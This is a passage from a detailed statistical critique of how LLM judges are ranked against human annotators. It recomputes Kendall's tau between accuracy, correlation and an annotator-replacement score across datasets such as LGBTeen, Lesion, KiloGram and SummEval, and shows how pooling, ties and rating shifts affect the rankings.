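Calderon and colleagues give the average τ but not the value for each dataset. Applying the formula for τ-b to their published scores, which have two decimals, produces the following:

| Dataset | Best judge on both scores | Pairs in the same order | Reversed pairs | Tied pairs | τ-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Gemini-Pro | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0.93 |
| LGBTeen | GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
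| MT-Bench | GPT-4o | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Framing | GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| CEBaB-A | Gemini-Pro | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |

The mean is 0.92, as reported. The same calculation with τ-a gives 0.88, because each of the five ties lowers τ-a slightly. Scores with more decimals would probably break these ties, and the mean would then be between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on whether the two rankings agreed on the newly ordered pairs.

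Framing has a tau of 1 despite a tie because Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v3 have the same accuracy and the same ρ, which removes the pair from both parts of the denominator. In the other four ties, the judges have equal accuracy but different ρ. On WAX, for example, Gemini-Flash and GPT-4o both have an accuracy of 0.38, but their ρ values are 0.69 and 0.73.

On each of the five datasets, the judge with the highest accuracy also has the highest ρ. This is the most useful result for somebody who needs only one judge. The winner's ρ is only 0.01 higher than the runner-up's on every dataset, so a different sample of items could easily have changed some of the winners, but then choosing the runner-up would have made little difference.

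### Why the rankings agree

Under the credit rule, ρ is usually higher than accuracy because a judge can get full credit for siding with a minority. If every judge gained the same amount, the two rankings would be identical. Two judges change places only if the less accurate one gains more than the other by an amount larger than the gap in their accuracy.

On these datasets, the gains vary much less than the accuracies do:

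| Dataset | Accuracy, lowest to highest | ρ minus accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| WAX | 0.17 to 0.39 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| LGBTeen | 0.47 to 0.63 | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| MT-Bench | 0.52 to 0.68 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Framing | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| CEBaB-A | 0.78 to 0.91 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

The gain can be very large without disturbing the order, as on WAX. The annotators there disagree so often that every judge's ρ is at least 0.31 above its accuracy, but the six gains are within 0.04 of one another. MT-Bench has the widest range of gains and also the lowest τ-b.

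Framing has two labels and three annotators per item, so the formulas for Judges P and Q apply and show where the real judges differ. The annotators' agreement of 0.79 implies that they were unanimous on about 68% of the items and split on the rest.

GPT-4o has a ρ of 0.92, so it contradicted a unanimous panel on about 8% of all items, or 12% of the unanimous ones. Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v3 each did so on 29% of the unanimous items. The judges were much closer on the split items, where GPT-4o sided with the majority about 62% of the time and the two weaker models about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the difference in quality was therefore on the unanimous items, where ρ and accuracy both penalise a wrong answer in full.

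The two rankings also agree more easily when judges differ widely in quality. The five datasets contain 75 pairs of judges. In 58 pairs, the accuracies differ by at least 0.03, and ρ always gives the same order as accuracy. In another 12, the accuracies differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, and ρ reverses the order of two pairs. The other five pairs have equal accuracies. The average of 0.92 therefore mostly reflects pairs that are easy to order, and gives little evidence of how the scores would order judges that are almost equally good.

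Comparing accuracy rankings from unrelated tasks helps show how much of the 0.92 reflects general differences in ability. The τ-b between the accuracy rankings of two different datasets averages 0.72 when LGBTeen is excluded. Between WAX and CEBaB-A it is 0.93, as high as the τ-b between accuracy and ρ on WAX. Some models were better than others at most tasks, and almost any sensible score would have reflected that difference.

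LGBTeen provides better evidence for ρ because its accuracy ranking is unusual. Gemini-Pro is last on LGBTeen but first or second on the other four datasets, and Mistral-v3 is third on LGBTeen but last or joint last on the others. The τ-b between LGBTeen's accuracy ranking and each of the others is between −0.30 and 0.21. Yet accuracy and ρ agree almost perfectly on LGBTeen, so their agreement there cannot come from an order of model quality that holds on every task.

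These six models are all from 2024. A shortlist of current models could contain more close pairs, which would lower τ without any change in either score. But recent models are not always close. The five that Han and Kim tested had kappas with the users' votes ranging from 0.05 to 0.30. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest, but it ran with its reasoning turned off, so part of the gap may come from the settings.

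### How precise τ is with six judges

Six judges make 15 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers τ by 2/15, or about 0.13, if there are no ties. On CEBaB-A, τ is 0.87 because the two rankings reverse one pair, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.1 has the higher accuracy (0.87 versus 0.86) but the lower ρ (0.89 versus 0.90).

Near-ties also count fully towards τ when the rankings agree. On WAX, Gemini-Pro leads Gemini-Flash in accuracy by 0.39 to 0.38. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.38 on 246 items is about 0.03, so this order is little better than a guess. It still adds as much to τ as Gemini-Pro's lead of 0.22 over Mistral-v3 does.

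If one ranking were a random shuffle, τ would average 0 with a standard deviation of

√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))]

which is about 0.35 for six judges. Six judges have 720 possible orders. For any given ranking, only six of these orders have a τ of 0.87 or more, a probability of 0.8%, but 49 have a τ of 0.6 or more, a probability of 7%. A single value of 0.87 is therefore hard to explain by chance, while 0.6 would miss the usual 5% threshold. *Magis-Bench* reports p-values below 10⁻¹³ for its correlations, which would be impossible with so few judges.

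Agreement above chance is to be expected, however, because accuracy and ρ use the same judge answers and human labels. A confidence interval is more useful because it can estimate how much τ would change with other items.

Calderon and colleagues give intervals for ρ but not for τ. Bootstrapping can produce one for τ, but it requires the individual labels, not just the published averages. For a dataset of 1,000 items, each bootstrap sample consists of 1,000 items drawn at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each sample gives an accuracy and a ρ for each of the six judges, and a τ between the two resulting rankings. After a thousand samples, the middle 95% of the τ values form an approximate confidence interval. If the order of two judges is uncertain, it will change from one sample to the next and widen the interval.

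On LGBTeen, it would be better to resample whole responses, each with its ten questions, because answers about the same response are related. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* similarly resamples search topics. Han and Kim resampled votes within each pair of chatbots, and the median τ over their five judges, 0.67, had an interval from 0.56 to 0.72. Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, so one reversal lowers τ less than it does with six judges, but they still call rank correlations over nine systems coarse. Each judge could have had a similar τ if its disagreements with the voters had been spread at random, although other evidence showed that the judges systematically favoured certain companies' chatbots.

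Resampling items keeps the same six judges throughout, so it supports claims only about those six. A claim about untested judges also has to allow for the choice of judges. Deutsch and colleagues measured how much this matters for automatic scores of summaries. They split both the systems and the documents in half, calculated a 95% interval for the system-level correlation from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. Intervals from resampling only documents contained it 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. Resampling both documents and systems raised this to between 82% and 98%.

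Even that remedy would work badly with six judges, because a random draw of six with replacement contains only about four different judges on average, and four judges form six pairs. Testing more judges would help far more than labelling more items.

### What pooling hides on LGBTeen

LGBTeen's τ-b of 0.97 combines ten questions that require rather different skills. Calderon and colleagues also published scores for each question, based on 88 items per question. The two rankings agree less consistently when τ-b is calculated from those scores. The human agreement figures in this table come from Lissak and colleagues.

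| Question | Human agreement | Best by accuracy | Best by ρ | τ-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness | 99% | Llama-3.1 | Llama-3.1 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | Mistral-v3 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |
| Emotional validation | 77% | GPT-4o and Mistral-v3 | GPT-4o and Mistral-v3 | 0.86 |
| Mental status | 53% | GPT-4o | Gemini-Pro | 0.28 |
| Personal circumstances | 59% | Llama-3.1 | Gemini-Flash | 0.87 |
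| Support networks | 65% | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Accuracy and resources | 73% | Gemini-Flash and GPT-4o | Gemini-Flash and GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 |
| Safety | 67% | Mistral-v3 | Mistral-v3 | 1.00 |
| Authenticity | 69% | Mistral-v3 | GPT-4o | 0.73 |
| Completeness | 63% | Llama-3.1 | Mistral-v3 | 0.50 |

The ten values average 0.67, well below the pooled 0.97, and on five of the questions the two scores rank different judges first. The questions with the highest and lowest human agreement fit the credit rule. On inclusiveness, the evaluators almost never disagreed, so there was little minority opinion to credit, and every judge's ρ is within 0.02 of its accuracy. Mental status has both the lowest human agreement and the lowest τ-b. The pattern is weaker for the questions in between, where safety has a perfect τ-b.

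Pooling raises τ-b partly because the judges' accuracy differs much more on a few questions than on the rest. It ranges from 0.18 to 0.73 on safety and from 0.20 to 0.66 on authenticity, but five of the six judges are between 0.77 and 0.82 on sensitivity. The questions with wide gaps largely determine the pooled order, and ρ and accuracy rank the judges in mostly the same order on those questions. Pooling also averages out some of the noise in samples of 88 items.

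Completeness, which asks whether a response covers everything in the teenager's situation, shows what the choice of score can change:

| Judge | Accuracy | ρ | ρ minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-v3 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Gemini-Flash | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

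Ten pairs are in the same order, three are reversed and two are tied, one on each score, so τ-b is (10 − 3)/14, or 0.50. The gains differ by up to 0.17 here, almost as much as the accuracies, which differ by up to 0.20. Mistral-v3 gains nearly twice as much as Llama-3.1, probably because it more often gave a label that at least one evaluator had chosen, even though it matched the majority less often.

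Some of the disagreement may be noise. Llama-3.1's lead in accuracy is five responses out of 88, about one standard error. Mistral-v3's lead in ρ is twice as large, but it depends on giving minority labels full credit. A researcher who wants the answer most people would give has a weak reason to choose Llama-3.1. The case for Mistral-v3 is somewhat stronger if any answer that a trained evaluator might give is acceptable.

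Either model would be a better choice for judging completeness than GPT-4o, which ranks first on the pooled data by both scores but, on completeness, only fifth of six by accuracy and fourth by ρ. Pooling the ten questions would therefore lead to a worse choice of completeness judge than using the wrong one of the two scores.

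## Rating and free-text tasks, where the average agreement hides differences

Accuracy and ρ both increase when a judge gives the same labels as people, which helps explain why they rank judges so similarly. With ratings, however, a judge can have a perfect Pearson correlation without ever matching the majority vote, as Judge Y did.

### Order and distance

Besides a constant shift, correlation ignores a stretched or squeezed scale, which results from multiplying all of a judge's ratings by the same positive number. Both can change ρ, which uses the root mean squared error for ratings. The square of that error has two parts:

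Σ(r − rₖ)² / K = (r − r̄)² + Σ(rₖ − r̄)² / K

The symbols are the same as before, and r̄ is the mean of the remaining annotators' ratings. The last term measures how much the remaining annotators differ from each other, so it is the same for the judge and for the left-out annotator. The judge therefore gets credit for an item exactly when its rating is at least as close to r̄ as the left-out annotator's rating.

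Suppose a judge rates three texts and is always one point below the panel's average. Two different panels of three people have rated the same texts.

| Text | Panel that agrees | Panel that disagrees | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

The judge's correlation with the average rating is 1 for both panels, but its ρ is 0 with the first panel and 0.67 with the second. In the first panel, every annotator matches the others exactly and the judge never does. In the second, the annotator who answered 2 on text 1 is exactly at the mean of the other two and beats the judge. The annotator who answered 3 is 1.5 points from the others' mean and loses to the judge, which is only 0.5 points from it. The annotator who answered 1 ties with the judge because they gave the same rating. The other two texts follow the same pattern.

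How much a shift lowers ρ therefore depends on how much people differ from one another. The same is true when a judge uses a narrower range of scores. A judge that answered 2.5, 3 and 3.5 would also have a correlation of 1 with both panels, but its ρ would be 0.33 with the first and 0.78 with the second.

Which measure is more useful depends on what the ratings are for. A constant shift matters to someone who publishes average scores or discards every text rated below 4, but not to someone choosing the better of two summaries, because both lose a point. It is also the easiest error to correct, because a researcher with human ratings for some of the items can estimate the shift and add it back. The ρ of an uncorrected judge may therefore understate how useful that judge could be.

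It helps to report both how similarly graders order the answers and how far apart their scores are. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, does this for its human graders. Three legal experts scored answers from 0 to 10, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and an average difference of 1.95 points. The benchmark's judge, an ensemble of language models, beat all three experts in the alt-test without any cost allowance. Because the experts were nearly two points apart on average, a judge could be consistently a point too strict and still do fairly well in such a test.

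### The four datasets behind the 0.84

The average τ of 0.84 that Calderon and colleagues report for rating and free-text tasks leaves out SummEval and covers four datasets:

- **CEBaB-S** has 711 restaurant reviews from the same collection as CEBaB-A. Ten crowd workers gave them from one to five stars.
- **10K Prompts** has 1,698 prompts for language models, some written by people and some by machines. Thirteen members of the community around Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, rated their quality from 1 to 5.
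- **Lesion** has 100 images of skin lesions. Six skilled annotators scored each image on five features related to melanoma.
- **KiloGram** has 993 tangrams, which 50 crowd workers described in a few words.

The τ-b values again come from the published scores. The conventional measure is correlation for the first three datasets and embedding similarity for KiloGram.

| Dataset | Judges | Best by conventional measure | Best by ρ | Pairs in the same order | Reversed pairs | Tied pairs | τ-b |
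|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | 6 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10K Prompts | 6 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Lesion | 4 | Gemini-Pro | Gemini-Pro | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| KiloGram | 4 | Gemini-Flash | Gemini-Flash | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |

The mean is 0.83, and the difference from the published 0.84 is probably due to rounding. No dataset has a value near the mean. Agreement is almost perfect on three of them, and all three reversed pairs are on 10K Prompts.

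Lesion and KiloGram have only four judges because Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v3 cannot process images. With four judges, a random order would match a given ranking perfectly one time in 24, and a single reversed pair lowers τ by about 0.33. These two datasets still count as much towards the mean as the two with six judges.

CEBaB-S provides the best evidence for ρ of the four. On the labelling datasets, most of the agreement came from pairs of judges with clearly different accuracies. Here all six correlations are between 0.75 and 0.80, but the order by ρ differs from the order by correlation only in breaking one tie. Some of this agreement may be luck. The standard error of a correlation of 0.78 on 711 items is about 0.015, which is more than most of the gaps between neighbouring judges, and a sample that raises a judge's result on one score will often raise it on the other. Still, close agreement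 is plausible on this task, because star ratings are so familiar that the models probably used the scale much as people do, which would leave few shifts to lower ρ.

### 10K Prompts, where the two scores choose different judges

| Judge | Correlation | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Gemini-Flash | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-v3 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
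| Llama-3.1 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Correlation and ρ rank different judges first, but GPT-4o-mini is the better choice. It leads GPT-4o by 0.04 on ρ, which reflects how close a judge's scores are to the annotators', and it beats 12 of the 13 annotators in the alt-test, compared with nine for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lead in correlation, which reflects how similarly the judge and the annotators order the items, is only 0.01, about half a standard error.

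In the lower half of the table, Gemini-Flash has nearly twice the correlation of Llama-3.1 but the same ρ. Gemini-Flash was evidently much better at telling good prompts from bad ones, but its ratings were probably further from people's in level or spread. A researcher who could correct the scale of the ratings, or who needed only the order of the prompts, would have good reason to prefer Gemini-Flash.

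Having few annotators per prompt may also have helped the weaker models. Prompts have 2.26 annotators on average, so most have only two. If the two answer 2 and 4, the judge gets full credit for any rating from 2 to 4. A judge can therefore get a good deal of credit by staying near the middle of the scale, even if it orders the prompts badly.

The 0.45 is imprecise because it comes from only six judges with three ties, and breaking the ties could move it anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60. Calderon and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on this dataset, with 15 judges and repeated samples of 100 prompts and three annotators. Twelve of the judges were four models, each given three kinds of instructions: a plain prompt, a prompt with four worked examples, and a prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning. The other three were ensembles that combined several models and prompts. The published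 averages give a τ-b of 0.56 across the 105 pairs of judges. Many of the judges share a model, so this is less evidence than 105 independent pairs would be, but it suggests that the weak agreement is not just due to chance in the original six.

The same experiment suggests that level and spread may matter on this dataset. Four worked examples raised Gemini-Flash's correlation only from 0.36 to 0.40 but raised its ρ from 0.66 to 0.76, as one would expect if the examples mainly taught the model how people use the scale. They didn't have this effect on every model, and GPT-4o became slightly worse on both scores. A researcher who tried all 15 would have picked GPT-4o-mini with four examples whether they used correlation or ρ.

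### Lesion, feature by feature

Lesion's τ of 1.00 comes from pooling five features: the lesion's asymmetry, its border irregularity, the number of colours, the presence of a bluish glow, and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope). Calderon and colleagues also published the scores for each feature. Each cell below gives the correlation, then ρ.

| Feature | Gemini-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-Flash | GPT-4o | τ-b |
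|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.15 / 0.65 | 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.39 / 0.57 | −0.33 |
| Blue glow | 0.58 / 0.95 | 0.49 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.91 | −0.18 |
| Border | 0.17 / 0.72 | 0.01 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.61 | −0.02 / 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Colour | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.89 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0.19 / 0.78 | 0.32 / 0.77 | 0.27 / 0.63 | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.00 |
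| Average of the five | 0.36 / 0.81 | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.62 | −0.33 |
| All features pooled | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 1.00 |

The rankings match on only one of the five features. GPT-4o has the highest correlation on asymmetry and blue glow, although it ranks last on the pooled data by both scores. On dermoscopic structures, Gemini-Pro has the lowest correlation but the highest ρ.

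The last two rows show where the perfect agreement comes from. For every judge, the pooled ρ equals the average of its values for the five separate features. The two must be at least approximately equal because ρ compares the judge and a person on one image and one feature at a time, and all five features have about the same number of comparisons. The pooled correlation, however, is about twice the average of the separate correlations, and for every judge it exceeds the correlation on any single feature.

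Pooling scores across features can raise the correlation when the features have different typical scores, as is likely for a count of colours and the presence of a glow. Suppose people give four images scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1 on one feature and 4, 5, 4 and 5 on another, and a judge gives 0, 0, 1 and 1 on the first and 4, 4, 5 and 5 on the second. The judge's correlation with people is exactly 0 on each feature, but it is 0.94 on the eight scores together because both people and the judge give higher scores on the second feature. The pooled correlation is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge assesses skin lesions.

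Pooling the features also makes correlation more sensitive to how far a judge's scores are from people's. If a judge scores one feature a point too low and the others accurately, the shift isn't constant across the pooled data, so it lowers the correlation. GPT-4o may be an example. Its correlation on border irregularity is about the same as GPT-4o-mini's, but its ρ is only 0.21, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, so its scores there were probably further from people's. An error like that would lower both the pooled correlation and the pooled ρ, which would help explain why GPT-4o comes last on both.

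Averaging the five correlations for Lesion instead of pooling the data would put Gemini-Flash first and GPT-4o second, and τ with the ranking by ρ would fall from 1.00 to −0.33. The averages for GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro are so close that rounding could have decided their order, but swapping them would raise τ only to 0. With either value, the mean τ over the four datasets would be between 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 0.83.

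However, the values for single features are rough because each is based on only 100 images. A correlation of 0.35, for example, has a standard error of about 0.09. The four correlations on colour, from 0.56 to 0.63, are therefore weak evidence of which judge is best. Border irregularity is the only feature with a perfect τ, and none of its correlations is far from zero. If every order of the judges were equally likely, the chance of a perfect match on at least one of the five features would be almost one in five. The separate values of τ remove most of the support that the pooled τ of 1.00 seemed to give for agreement between correlation and ρ, but they don't prove that the two conflict on these features.

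Anyone choosing a judge for this task should look at the features separately. All four models passed the alt-test on colour and blue glow but failed it on asymmetry and border irregularity, so none was a good substitute for people in judging a lesion's shape. If one model has to score every feature, Gemini-Pro is a reasonable choice because it has the highest ρ on four of the five.

### KiloGram and the choice of embedding model

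For the tangram descriptions, both the conventional score and ρ depend on an embedding model, which turns each description into a vector (a list of numbers). The similarity of two descriptions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. Calderon and colleagues used the embedding model e5-large-v2 for their main results and repeated the analysis with three others. The table gives the average similarity, then ρ.

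| Embedding model | Humans (similarity) | Gemini-Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.43 |
| GIST-Embedding-v0 | 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.42 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.49 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.48 |

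Gemini-Flash is first by ρ with all four embedding models. Gemini-Pro is last with two of them, third with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and second with UAE-Large-V1. The τ between the rankings by ρ under e5-large-v2 and UAE-Large-V1 is only 0.33. Yet the rankings by similarity and ρ agree closely under every embedding model, with a τ-b of 0.91 or 1.00. The choice of embedding model therefore affected the ranking much more than the choice between similarity and ρ did, and the 0.91 in the average does not measure this difference.

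The choice of embedding model also affected whether an LLM could replace human annotators. Gemini-Flash passed the alt-test with e5-large-v2, beating 66% of the annotators, and with GIST-Embedding-v0, beating 62%. It failed with the other two embedding models, beating 42% and 32%.

Much of the 0.78 similarity among descriptions as varied as "kite" and "yoga pose" comes from how the embedding model works. Hugging Face's documentation for *e5 large*, a model of the same family, describes scores between about 0.7 and 1.0 as normal. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion on the same platform, a developer attributes this to training with a temperature of 0.01 instead of the more usual 0.05. Temperature controls how sharply the model separates matching texts from others. The lower value narrows the range of scores, though the developer's early experiments suggested that it improves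 their order.

ρ has a real advantage here. It depends only on whether the judge's description or the left-out person's is more similar to the rest, so squeezing all the similarities evenly would not change it. Under e5-large-v2, the judges' similarities differ by no more than 0.02 while their ρ values range from 0.43 to 0.61. Similarities are also easy to misread. The paper's overview of its datasets gives a human similarity of 0.28 for KiloGram, and its main results give 0.77 to 0.79 for the judges, which would suggest that the models were far better than people. But the 0.28 comes from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Under e5-large-v2 the human figure is 0.78.

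### Using ranks in place of ratings

Calderon and colleagues suggest a rank-based version of ρ for researchers who care only about order. It ranks each annotator's items from the lowest-rated (rank 1) to the highest, ranks the judge's items the same way, and uses the root mean squared error to measure the distance between ranks.

Using ranks reverses the order of the two judges on the six summaries from the first example. Judge X, which gave four of the six the same rating, had a ρ of 0.72, and Judge Y had 0.61. If summaries with equal ratings share their average rank, Judge X's ρ falls to 0.22 and Judge Y's rises to 0.83, which puts Judge Y first, as correlation did.

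Converting ratings to ranks removes stretching and squeezing of the scale as well as shifts, for both the judge and the annotators. If one annotator is always strict and another always lenient, their ranks may agree perfectly even though their ratings never do. The judge is then compared with annotators who agree more with each other, so its ρ can go down as well as up. On 10K Prompts, using ranks would probably help Gemini-Flash relative to Llama-3.1, whose ratings follow people's much less closely.

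The variant has practical difficulties on datasets like these. Calderon and colleagues don't specify how to rank items with equal ratings, and with 711 reviews and five possible star ratings, nearly every review shares its rating with many others. If tied reviews share an average rank, the distance between two neighbouring ratings depends on how many reviews received them. For somebody who gave 100 reviews four stars and 300 reviews five stars, the two ratings are 200 ranks apart. With 20 and 40 reviews, they would be 30 ranks apart.

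Ranks are also hard to compare if people rated different items. On 10K Prompts, each annotator rated an average of about 296 of the 1,698 prompts, and rank 200 is near the end of a list of 296 but near the start of the judge's full list. On Lesion, a researcher would have to rank the images separately for each feature, because a single ranking of all 500 scores would again reward a judge for knowing which features tend to have high scores.

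## SummEval, where the rankings reverse

On 10K Prompts, correlation and ρ agreed only weakly about which judges were best. On SummEval they mostly contradict each other.

| Judge | Correlation | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Gemini-Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-v3 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Only four of the 15 pairs of judges are in the same order in both rankings and the other 11 are reversed, so τ is (4 − 11)/15, or −0.47. Mistral-v3 has by far the lowest correlation but the highest ρ. If Calderon and colleagues had included SummEval in their average for rating and free-text tasks, the recomputed figure would have been 0.57 instead of 0.83.

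Noise is unlikely to explain the reversal, because each judge gave 6,400 ratings, and a correlation of 0.5 on that many ratings has a standard error of about 0.01. The reversal comes from how the judges and the experts used the rating scale.

### Three experts and 1,600 summaries

For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had 16 automatic summarisers each summarise the same 100 news articles. Three experts who had written academic work on summarisation rated the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another, and fluency is the quality of each sentence on its own. Consistency is whether the article supports every statement in the summary, and relevance is whether the summary keeps to the important content.

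A summary can score high on one aspect and low on another. One summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency.

The experts rated in two rounds. In the second, they could see each other's scores and rechecked those that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. Krippendorff's α rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Calderon and colleagues probably used the revised ratings, because the experts' ratings in their version have an average correlation of 0.74. The revision matters because a shifted scale lowers ρ more when the experts agree closely.

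Five crowd workers rated the same summaries, and their average ratings barely correlated with the experts'. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Calderon and colleagues used only the experts' ratings, so their SummEval results measure how well each judge agrees with the three experts.

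The summarisation systems date from 2017 to 2019, and several copied whole sentences from the article, which rarely introduces a false statement. All but three systems averaged at least 4.65 for consistency, and most were also close to 5 for fluency.

### The reversal comes from consistency and fluency

Calderon and colleagues published separate scores for the four aspects, and τ-b varies widely across aspects. Each cell gives the correlation, then ρ.

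| Aspect | GPT-4o | Gemini-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-Pro | Llama-3.1 | Mistral-v3 | τ-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.47 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.70 | 0.17 / 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Relevance | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.63 | 0.38 / 0.74 | 0.16 / 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Fluency | 0.43 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.16 / 0.48 | 0.14 |
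| Consistency | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.10 / 0.87 | −0.73 |

Mistral-v3 has the lowest correlation on all four aspects. By ρ it is last on coherence and fourth on relevance, but first by a wide margin on fluency and consistency. Its pooled ρ is the average of the four values, so these two aspects put it first overall. GPT-4o-mini's ρ is higher than Mistral-v3's by 0.17 on coherence and 0.20 on relevance, but lower by 0.27 on fluency and 0.41 on consistency.

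Mistral-v3 accounts for almost all of the disagreement on fluency. Removing it raises τ-b from 0.14 for all six judges to 0.74 for the other five. On consistency, more of the judges contribute to the disagreement, and τ-b is still −0.60 without Mistral-v3.

The experts gave nearly everything a 5 on exactly these two aspects. This dominance of one label is called label imbalance. The next table shows how often each judge answered 5.

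| | Consistency: share of 5s | Consistency: ρ | Fluency: share of 5s | Fluency: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89% | | 88% | |
| Mistral-v3 | 97% | 0.87 | 37% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1 | 58% | 0.68 | 9% | 0.20 |
| Gemini-Flash | 39% | 0.51 | 1% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.44 | 3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 0.46 | 1% | 0.21 |
| Gemini-Pro | 18% | 0.32 | 0% | 0.15 |

On consistency, ranking the models by how many 5s they gave almost reproduces the ranking by ρ. The τ between the two orders is 0.87, with only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reversed. The models with the best correlations mostly answered 4 where the experts answered 5. A shift of this kind doesn't affect a model's correlation, but it makes the model lose nearly every comparison under ρ.

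Mistral-v3 gave a 4 or a 5 at least 96% of the time on every aspect, not just consistency. For relevance, it gave a 5 to 95% of the summaries, while the experts gave a 5 to only 22%. Its high ratings happened to match the experts' ratings on consistency and partly on fluency.

The relevance ratings show that being too strict can lower a judge's ρ as much as being too generous. The experts' ratings averaged 3.79, while GPT-4o's averaged more than a point lower, at 2.56, and Mistral-v3's more than a point higher, at 4.94. GPT-4o was much better at telling relevant summaries from irrelevant ones, but its ρ was lower, at 0.50 against Mistral-v3's 0.56.

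### How a judge that always answers 5 succeeds

The extreme case is a constant judge, which gives every item the same rating. On a summary that all three experts rated 5, a judge that answers 5 gets full credit and one that answers 4 gets none. As with labels, matching two of the three experts also gets full credit. A judge that always answers 5 therefore loses credit only on summaries that most of the experts rated below 5, and there are few of these for consistency and fluency.

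An item contributes to the numerator of the correlation formula only if the judge's rating differs from the judge's average. If a judge gives every item the same rating, no item contributes, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the correlation is undefined.

Suppose three experts rate 100 summaries and always agree, giving 90 of them a 5 and the other ten a 2. Judge R identifies all ten bad summaries but often scores the good ones a little too low.

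| | Constant judge | Judge R |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on the 90 good summaries | 5 on all | 5 on 40, 4 on 50 |
| Answers on the 10 bad summaries | 5 on all | 2 on all |
| Correlation | undefined | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| ρ | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If the constant judge gave one good summary a 4 instead of its usual score, its correlation would be defined, at −0.03, and its ρ would still be 0.89.

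The constant judge would also pass the alt-test. It ties with each expert 90 times and loses ten times, so with the allowance for experts (ε = 0.2) it clearly beats all three. Judge R would beat none of them. The reverse probability separated Judges P and Q earlier, but here it is 1 for both the constant judge and Judge R. Using ranks instead of ratings puts Judge R first, but its ρ is only 0.10, against 0 for the constant judge, because Judge R's 4s and 5s get different ranks while the experts' 90 good summaries all share one.

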